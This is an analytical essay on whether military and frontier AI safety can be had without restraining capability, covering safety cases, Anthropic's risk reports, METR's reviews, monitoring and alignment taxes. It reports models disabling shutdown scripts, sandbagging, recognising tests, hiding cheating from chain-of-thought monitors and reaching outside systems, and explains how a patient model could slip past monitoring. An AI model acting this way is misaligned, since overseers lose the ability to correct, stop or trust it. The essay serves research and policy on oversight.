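These are rough estimates, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. But they suggest that a six-week delay in training would set progress back by only a few days, because researchers keep working while the training run waits and can start it later with better methods. A government could therefore announce this kind of pause in training and give up very little progress.

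### Critics who want a stop and critics who don't

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver should stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the assumption that careful engineering and moderate caution will make the risk acceptable.

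Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would be a blunder because AI progress would later resume from a worse position (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*). He is more sympathetic to pacing, but he says nobody knows what it means in practice and worries that policymakers in a hurry will choose a flawed version.

Alek Westover, also of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) against a rule requiring a company to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Nobody knows how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so by the logic of if-then commitments the rule should stop the work. Westover expects that it usually won't, because the auditors will have no agreed standard and will be under heavy pressure to let the company continue. He expects them to accept weak arguments and the company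 to carry on as before, with the auditors' approval. He also acknowledges that the rule might stop work for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

Anthropic's policy used to list the safeguards required at each capability level. For future levels, it now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong. A national authority that certified its own army's AI would also be judging itself, and a war would give it an extra reason to approve the system.

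Westover would prefer limits that apply whatever the auditors conclude, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. A limit like this is easier to state than a safety condition, and it is plainly a form of capability restraint.

Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take and how long a country can slow down before a rival overtakes it. If the safety work takes less time, a country can slow down alone until the work is done and still keep its lead. Amodei hopes for large safety gains in a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

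Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about the US lead, arguing that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A country without that margin has less time for delay, so the same safety condition would burden it more.

### AI that does AI research

With most dangerous abilities, a developer can block the harmful use and keep the rest. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents takes little away from a chemistry student, or from an army that wants help with logistics. This approach doesn't work well for AI research, because the danger is that models will improve faster than people can understand and control them, and the developer also wants faster improvement. A rule that slows improvement for safety's sake therefore also limits how quickly the developer can gain capability.

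Anthropic's definition of the threshold shows the overlap. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably in part because of automated research. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. A developer that prevented this acceleration would also forgo the models it would produce.

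The policy lists some measures for this stage that don't slow research, such as logging all critical development work and testing models for dangerous goals. These would help catch a model that sabotages its successor. Mowshowitz argues that they don't address the central threat, a rapid gain in capability that leaves people unable to keep up. If he is right, these measures are worth having, but restraining capability is still essential.

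During its 14-day wait, Anthropic will not use a new model on work meant to improve the capabilities of future models, but the wait does not cover safety research. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a model that finds errors in training software helps both kinds of research. Compliance is also hard to check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a simple waiting period requires auditors to know what a company's computers are doing, since the company could otherwise continue the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

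The best case for separating safety from capability restraint comes from an economic model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026) describes a laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking extra power for safety from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers doesn't delay them but makes service worse for a while. In Gan's main calculation, taking it from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

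An army that trains its own models could do something similar by taking computers away from the units that use today's systems. It would lose some current service but keep its research on schedule. But even Gan's more hopeful result leaves a 14% chance of catastrophe, which few governments would want to certify as safe. The result also depends on how much an extra computer improves safety, and nobody has measured that for these systems.

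A limit on automated research has another drawback for a military programme. An army that has slowed its research for a year can't recover the whole year by lifting the limit in wartime, though it could regain its old speed at once by removing an approval step. Because the delay can't be fully undone, the army would resist such a limit, and a rival would find it more reassuring than most safety practices.

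### Would ordinary safety engineering ban military AI?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the methods needed to address unsafe military AI already exist. Engineers who build nuclear plants and defence systems work to risk thresholds that society set long ago, and they must show that a system meets them before anyone relies on it. In Khlaaf and West's view, AI companies have replaced these methods with vaguer ones of their own and have used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. They want AI models to face the same standards as any other safety-critical system, which many of today's models would probably fail to meet.

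Such a standard can be too demanding to meet by testing alone. In civil aviation, a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. As a rule of thumb, *n* hours without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour, so testing would take three billion hours without a failure. A hundred drones flying ten hours a day would need more than 8,000 years. Aircraft makers instead examine the design and show why each part will behave as intended. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

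A looser standard would be achievable. If an army accepts one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the same hundred drones could supply the evidence in 300 days, provided that none fails and the enemy behaves as the testers expected. A major update to the model could mean restarting the test.

Applying the strict standard would keep most such systems out of service for years, so in practice it would work as a ban. But unlike a restraint declaration, it would let a system enter service as soon as the required evidence exists, however powerful the system is. It is also debatable how much the army loses, because a targeting model that fails unpredictably doesn't give it reliable targeting in the first place.

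That reply works less well in a war. A commander who is losing may prefer a system that fails once in a thousand hours to no system at all, and may be right if the alternative is an exhausted crew that fails more often. To that commander, the aviation standard takes away a real advantage. Whether it does depends largely on whether the standard compares the system with perfection or with the people it would replace.

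### What each gate leaves to the state

A gate can come at several points in a system's life, and each leaves something different in the government's hands.

| The gate blocks | What the state can still use |
|---|---|
| Training | Earlier models only |
| Internal use | Earlier models, with the new one finished and in storage |
| Public release | The new model, through the developer or directly |
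| Military fielding | The new model for research, planning and exercises |

A condition on public release can remove everyone's access to a model except the government's. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models still existed in the meantime, and export controls restrict whom a company may supply, not what the government may use. An executive order the same month went further by calling for a voluntary scheme to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release.

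Two days before the withdrawal, Amodei had asked for stronger government powers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including loss of control and automated research. A government with such powers could keep a model off the market on safety grounds while its own agencies continued to use it.

A certificate for a military programme would mean little if it covered only public release, since armies don't release their targeting systems to the public. Requiring a certificate before fielding would do more, because it would keep an untested system out of operations, where its failures could hurt people in other countries, while letting the army go on developing it. But the army would then hold a finished weapon, and a government at war might need only a signature to put it into service.

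A fielding gate would also not prevent accidents that happen before fielding. The British institute's agents and Anthropic's models reached other people's systems during tests, before any decision about fielding could have arisen. To prevent these accidents, an army would also need conditions on training and internal use, and those are the conditions that can leave it without the new model altogether.

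## How much of today's safety rests on models being too weak to do harm?

Before a system can pass a deployment gate, someone has to argue that it is safe. Several industries do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Its Ministry of Defence also asks suppliers of military equipment for them.

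### Unable, prevented or trusted

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make for the safety of an advanced AI system. An inability argument is that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. A control argument is that the system might be able to cause one, but the measures around it would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause one even if it could. In the fourth, deference, which is meant for much more powerful systems, people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have already proved credible.

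Suppose an army uses an AI agent to manage an ammunition depot, and worries that the agent might break into a nearby fire-control network. The army could argue that the agent is too poor a hacker to get in, that the depot has no connection to the network and guards watch for new connections, or that the agent has no tendency to attack other systems. If the army buys a much more capable agent, the first argument fails. The army has to check the second again, because a better hacker may find a connection that nobody knew about. The third may still hold, but only if the new agent's tendencies are as good as the old one's.

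An inability argument requires capability to stay low, and a control argument often requires limits on access and autonomy that make a system less useful. A trustworthiness argument doesn't limit how capable the system can be. Other industries rarely rely on inability. Regulators certify airliners, for example, even though a crash could kill everyone on board. If AI developers could argue for safety as aircraft makers do, a state could certify a very powerful system without restraining its capability.

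### Anthropic's eight claims

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering its models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models included Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

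The main worry is that a model with wide access inside an organisation could use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, including a model sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers, or undermining decisions in a major government. It divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds. Unknown misalignment can be *pervasive*, appearing across a broad range of situations, or *context-dependent*, appearing in only a few.

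For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Greater capability can raise the last two factors together. If a new model could do twice as much harm and twice the share of it would get past the safeguards, the risk would be four times as high, even if the model were no more likely to be misaligned.

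Anthropic makes eight main claims. It does not sort them by kind of argument, and several use more than one kind, but they fall roughly into the following groups.

| Anthropic's claim | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited capability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Dispositions |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Dispositions |
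| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Dispositions and limited capability |
| 5. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known and unknown context-dependent misalignment is likely | Safeguards |
| 6. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely | Safeguards |
| 7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Anthropic's own foresight |
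| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Safeguards and people's motives |

Only two of the eight claims openly depend on limited capability, but the first supports most of the rest. It says that Anthropic's models have limited covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine their developer's oversight. Anthropic argues that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping a plan out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing the right moment to misbehave. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic itself says many other claims would fail if this one were false.

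In Claim 3, Anthropic infers that its models probably don't have severe pervasive misalignment, because it has tested and used them widely without seeing any. That inference is reasonable if testing and use would reveal a misaligned model, but a model that could hide its aims would produce the same evidence.

The argument about safeguards has a similar weakness, because weak monitoring is enough only against a model clumsy enough to make many attempts. Anthropic expects a model bent on harm to do this, with some attempts made under monitoring and at least one caught. If monitors catch each attempt with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Even if *q* is only 5%, a model that tries a hundred times has a more than 99% chance of being caught. A model that waits for one good opportunity has a 5% chance of being caught, or no chance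 if it has worked out what the monitors don't cover.

Anthropic says its analysis is limited because its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and because capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz accepts that Claim 1 is probably true for now but expects it to become less true over time. He had expected stronger arguments and came away slightly less confident that the risk was low.

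### METR's three reviews

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about misalignment three times. It broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, but its reasons changed as the models improved.

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which dealt with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was not presented as a safety case. Bowman and colleagues made three general claims, the first two of which are inability arguments. They claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, and that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. Their third claim was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across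 conversations.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It suspected that Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written thoughts, but considered this unlikely to lead to significant sabotage, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. METR also thought that an expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among a thousand attempts, might let Opus 4 reliably complete many software tasks lasting an hour or more. It wrote that even this would probably be far below the ability needed for serious sabotage.

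By March 2026 the model was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's case included a claim headed "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment". Anthropic was checking the model's dispositions with tests that the model was supposedly too weak to defeat. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it worried that the model could recognise tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

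A military authority would struggle to find that last kind of evidence. An army's secret targeting system has no public users, and it may not face a determined enemy until it is used in a war. Exercises would help, but a model that can recognise when it is being tested may also be able to tell that an exercise isn't real.

The third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared in October and covered the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

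METR described its review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method during Anthropic's checks but changed no conclusions. A company's veto is a good reason to distrust praise, but less of a reason to distrust criticism the company allowed into print. The narrow scope is a bigger limitation, because reviewers with more access might have found evidence that made the safeguards look better or worse. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public had already led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

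### Why inability arguments expire

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*. METR staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the length of task that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

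These figures roughly indicate how long an inability argument lasts. Suppose a kind of sabotage would take a skilled person *H* hours, and an authority considers a system safe while its horizon is shorter than that. If the trend continues, the argument stops holding after 3.6 × log₂(*H*/27) months.

| Work needed for the sabotage | Months until the horizon reaches it |
|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 2 |
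| One working month (160 hours) | 9 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 |

A model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable for sabotage, where one mistake could expose it. But even if sabotage requires so much reliability that the model's useful horizon is a tenth as long, each date comes only about a year later.

Time horizons on software tasks are also an imperfect guide to the danger, because models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A saboteur that can write excellent code but can't judge which plan will work is less dangerous than its time horizon suggests. But developers want models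 to have better judgement too, so they are unlikely to preserve this weakness on purpose.

A model can also still lack a dangerous ability when the available evidence can no longer establish this. In June 2026 METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR believed that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on background trends and a little information from Anthropic. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had made the corresponding claim about Opus 4 for tasks longer than tens of minutes.

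Harder tests take more skilled labor to prepare. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, and with 160-hour tasks it takes 16,000 hours, or about eight working years. Evaluators may have to rely on the developer instead. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also used background trends and a small number of its own tests.

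Anthropic's arguments about automated research have run into the same difficulty. By February, its models had passed most of its autonomy tests, so its case that they could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

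Test results can also understate what a model can do. A model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly. Anthropic argued in 2025 that sandbagging on general ability tests would serve few strategic purposes, since a model that looks weak gets less access. METR disagreed, because such a model could be waiting for a better opportunity. Testers may also use too little computing power. If making a thousand attempts and voting among them can produce better work than one attempt, an army that certified its system after small-scale tests could get better performance from it in a war by using more computers.

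### What a certificate of inability promises

A national authority might certify an army's planning agent as safe because it can't carry out a complex plan without help. If the army later builds an agent that can, the authority has to withdraw the certificate or find a different argument for safety. If no other argument is available, the army can keep the certificate only by leaving the agent as it is, so the certificate effectively limits the agent's capability.

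A certificate of inability is also a poor limit because it may describe only how weak the system was on the day of the test, whereas a restraint declaration states what the government has agreed not to exceed. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a certificate renewed annually would need a tenfold margin at the start. Withdrawing the certificate would also reveal to rivals that the army's AI had improved, which gives the authority a reason to renew it on weak evidence.

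This doesn't apply equally to every inability. An army loses nothing of value if its planning agent can't deceive the army's officers. Anthropic's first claim in 2025 was about general unreliability, which any customer would want fixed, while its first claim in August 2026 was about covert capabilities, which hardly any customer wants. A state could gladly promise to keep its AI bad at hiding things from its operators, as long as it can improve everything else.

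It is doubtful that a model can become much more capable while remaining unable to deceive its overseers. A model that plans well enough to mislead an enemy commander may be able to mislead its own, and one that solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning leaves its overseers less to read. An army could insist on readable reasoning and accept slower or weaker performance, but it would again be giving up capability for safety. If developers find ways to improve planning without improving concealment, the argument that a model is safe because it cannot hide its actions could hold for much longer than the argument that it is too weak to do harm.

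### Evidence for 2026, or for good?

People who think safety is separable from restraint can reply that all of this describes only today's methods. Clymer and colleagues expected that as AI became more powerful, developers would rely less on models' inability to do harm, and more on control and then on trustworthiness. Anthropic's case still depends on weak models in 2026, but that may only mean that the later arguments aren't ready.

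Anthropic has deliberately trained models to be misaligned to learn whether it would notice. This tests the detection methods instead of assuming that the model is too weak to hide its misalignment. So far the misbehaviour produced this way has not been subtle, so catching it is little evidence that the methods would catch a model that conceals its aims well.

The reply needs a method for establishing a model's dispositions even when the model can deceive its testers, and nobody has one yet. Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes, refers to what a person could see with "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Models may simply have learned to do well on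 the tests that companies use. Cotra also finds companies' current claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and thinks evaluators should first concentrate on producing better evidence.

A government deciding whether to sign a certificate in the next year or two therefore can't assume that a trustworthiness argument will be available for its most capable systems. It could write the certificate so that, as other kinds of evidence appear, they can replace evidence that a model is too weak to do harm. Until then, its authority could honestly certify a powerful system only if the safeguards would work against a model that might be trying to defeat them.

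## Which safety measures leave capability intact?

Several safety measures don't depend on limiting a system's capability. An army can record everything its AI agent does, or protect the agent's software from theft, without making the agent worse at its job. If measures like these could provide most of the safety needed, a state could certify its military AI as safe and go on making it more capable.

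### Measures that leave the model alone

Protecting a model's weights reduces the risk of losing control because it stops thieves from running the model without its safeguards and stops the model from copying itself to computers outside its owner's control. One method is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying out a terabyte of weights takes about 116 days, but written answers still get through easily.

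Protecting a model's weights from theft does not make the model less capable, so in principle this measure can be separated from capability restraint, and armies want to keep their models from spies anyway. The separation is harder to maintain once the model leaves the data centre. If a drone carries its own copy of the weights and crashes, the enemy may recover them. The army could keep the model in the data centre and steer the drone by radio, but then jamming the signal would cut the drone off.

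A shutdown switch limits the harm from a malfunction as long as the system doesn't interfere with it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested whether models would interfere by giving them simple tasks and a script that would switch them off partway through. Several models sometimes disabled the script, even when instructed not to, and in some set-ups they did so in up to 97% of runs. An army should therefore put the switch where the system can't reach it, for example on the power supply, and test it regularly.

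A ten-minute shutdown test every week takes a system out of service for 0.1% of the time. Maintaining the ability to work without the system costs much more. If an AI agent has replaced two hundred supply clerks, no officer will want to switch it off in a war unless someone can take over the work. But an army that keeps clerks in reserve is also better prepared for an enemy attack on the system, so it may consider the money well spent.

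Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does, and may reveal an aim that ordinary testing misses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Reading a model's internals doesn't change its capabilities, and the main expense is skilled staff. However, interpretability can't yet establish what a very capable model would do.

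Incident reports let other developers fix a weakness before they suffer the same failure, and they help a neighbouring government tell an accident from an attack. They don't affect the system, but they can reveal what it can do. If an army reports that its agent broke out of a secure test network, every reader learns that the army has an agent that can do this. A short report can still warn other operators without explaining how the system got in or out. For example, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June.

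Monitoring has some of the best published figures on how much performance a safety measure takes away. In *Ctrl-Z* (2025), Bhatt and colleagues gave an AI agent 257 system administration tasks and tested whether a monitor could stop it from secretly downloading and running malicious code. When a step looked suspicious, their system made the agent write it again several times. A sabotaging agent might produce another harmful version, which adds to the evidence against it, or a harmless one that can safely run instead. The best version of the system cut the attack success rate from 58% to 7% and reduced an honest agent's performance by 5%. Most armies would accept a 5% loss for that protection, but a 7% attack success rate is still far too high for an agent connected to weapons.

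Monitoring also uses computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2025) reported that filters against dangerous chemical and biological requests increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's later version runs a light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a check that uses more computing power. Suppose the light check adds 1% to the computing power an exchange needs, the heavier check adds 25%, and 2% of exchanges need both. The average increase is then 1% + 0.02 × 25%, or 1.5%. These filters guard against misuse, but the same arrangement would work for a monitor that looks for signs of a disobedient agent.

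### The three parts of the alignment tax

Unlike these measures, training a model to behave as its developers intend changes the model itself. It lowers the chance that the model will attempt something harmful, instead of catching the attempt. But it can also damage the model's other abilities. Researchers have measured this damage since at least 2021, when Askell and colleagues at Anthropic studied what they called alignment taxes.

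Researchers who work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often call the capability lost in safety training the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it using the change in a model's reasoning score, Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J(θ₀) is the score before safety training and J(θ) is the score after. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop; otherwise there is no tax.

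Apart from any effect on performance, safety training takes development effort and may delay the finished system. The effort can be modest. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. This took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally, though that figure leaves out the work of the contractors who wrote and ranked example answers.

When AI is improving quickly, a delay can matter more than a small loss of performance. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which gives a rough way to convert a performance loss into an equivalent delay. If safety training shortens a model's time horizon by a fraction *x*, progress makes up the loss in 3.6 × log₂(1/(1 − *x*)) months.

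| Loss of time horizon | Time for progress to make it up |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 8 days |
| 20% | About 5 weeks |
| 50% | 3.6 months |

By the same arithmetic, an army that waits six weeks for safety tests has a model with a time horizon about 23% shorter than it could have had on that date. A state that wants to limit this loss should do as much of the safety work as possible during development.

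### Safety training on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had become less safe while learning to reason. Training on examples of safe behaviour restored the models' safety but significantly reduced their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The study compared two sets of examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. DirectRefusal, which taught the models to refuse harmful requests outright, made them safer than SafeChain did but reduced their accuracy more. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training.

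Others have tried to reduce the loss of capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning and trains the rest for safety. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off between safety and capability, which is hard to reconcile with how much DirectRefusal's short refusals reduce capability. *SAVeR²* starts with examples of safe reasoning, selects training problems of moderate difficulty, and then rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

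These methods don't yet reliably prevent safety training from reducing capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier safety training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. In one comparison, the best remedy was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model into one. The survey reports that a slight loss remains even with such remedies.

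Training can also make a model both safer and more useful. In 2022, people who rated InstructGPT's answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, because it did what they asked. Later that year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training for helpful and harmless answers made small models worse on standard language tests but improved their larger models. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI taught models to reason about written safety rules, which reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals.

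These experiments are probably a poor guide to how much capability an army would lose through its own safety training. Much of the safety training in them teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which guards against misuse by the people who give the orders. An army worried about loss of control instead wants a model that carries out lawful orders to attack and doesn't exceed them. Training for this might reduce capability less, because it resembles the instruction-following training that made InstructGPT more useful, or it might reduce capability more if the model has to abandon effective plans whenever they go slightly beyond its orders.

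### The price of readable reasoning

A person or a second AI model can read the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes, called its *chain of thought*, and may catch a harmful plan before the model acts. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that reading a model's chain of thought exposed cheating on coding tasks much more often than watching its actions alone. But when they trained a model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. They suggested that developers may have to give up this kind of training even though it might improve the model in other ways, a sacrifice they called a "monitorability tax."

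Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, described another tradeoff in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power overall. An army with spare computers could therefore make its model's reasoning easier to monitor without getting worse answers. This would suit a planning system that can run overnight, but it would be too slow for an air-defence system that must respond within two seconds.

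*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that readable reasoning can also emerge as a by-product of rewarding models for answers that a program can check. Monitorability was only weakly and inconsistently linked to capability. As mathematical ability rose, reasoning about mathematics became easier to monitor in one small model but harder in another. Training one model only to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tests rewarding models directly for reasoning that helps an observer predict their behaviour. This worked even on models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor, though further training might undo the gains.

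Others would design models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes dividing a model into modules with separate abilities, so an observer could see which ones it was using. It puts the capability loss of similar designs at the equivalent of a few percentage points in cost, but the estimate is second-hand, and nobody has yet built such a system at full scale.

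A readable chain of thought does not guarantee safety. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitors can miss what drives a model's behaviour even when the model needs the written steps to do the task. The experiments involved only harmless behaviour, so the failure rate for dangerous plans is unknown. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that current evidence does not establish that the written steps accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

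*Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that recent models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Requiring readable reasoning is therefore likely to reduce capability more as models improve. An army that requires written steps loses little capability only while its models still need those steps for hard work.

### Why a commander wants control

In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it, killing most of the crew. No navy wants a torpedo like that, however powerful its warhead. Commanders want obedient AI for the same reason, so control makes AI more useful to a military.

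The most persuasive argument for separating safety from restraint is that many ordinary failures also make a system less useful, so its users want them fixed. If a targeting system keeps attacking its own side's vehicles, the army notices, pays for the damage and has a strong reason to fix the fault. The fix may even increase the system's capability, because the repaired system wins more battles than the faulty one.

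The argument is much weaker for failures that are rare and mostly hurt other countries. Suppose an AI programme has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the country running the programme would suffer a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A safety measure that prevents the accident for $300 million a year would be worth the money for the world as a whole, but it would cost that country more than it saves.

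An officer would probably never see such an accident either, because the chance of witnessing one in their own programme over a thirty-year career is about 0.3%. But they would see the $300 million cost every year and could think of other uses for the money.

Countries could solve the problem by all adopting the measure. If five countries run similar programmes and each would suffer a tenth of the damage from any accident, universal adoption would save each country an expected $500 million a year at a cost of $300 million. A safety certificate helps by letting each government know that it is getting something in return for its payment. But each country would do better still if the other four paid and it didn't, since it would save $400 million without spending anything. Self-interest is therefore not enough to make a state pay for control of the same accidents that its neighbours most want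 a certificate to cover.

These figures are for a country that ignores harm to others and can estimate the chance of an accident. If a government believed that a runaway system would destroy its own country too, it would have a much stronger reason to adopt safety measures. Governments may disagree more about whether that would happen than about how much to care for their neighbours.

Better control can also make a rival feel less secure, even if the rival welcomes the certificate. A more obedient army of drones is less likely to attack by accident but more effective when its commander orders an attack.

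### When safety research makes AI more capable

Safety research can have the opposite problem of adding capability. Learning from human preferences, the method behind InstructGPT, came partly from researchers who wanted to make AI systems pursue the right goals. It later helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Interpretability has had similar effects on a smaller scale. In 2022, "Hungry Hungry Hippos" introduced H3, an alternative to the standard design of language models, and tested ideas for it on tasks based on a mechanism that interpretability researchers had found inside existing models.

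Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that researchers should improve safety relative to general capability and avoid projects that advance both together. A project that makes models safer by making them better at everything may bring dangerous systems closer.

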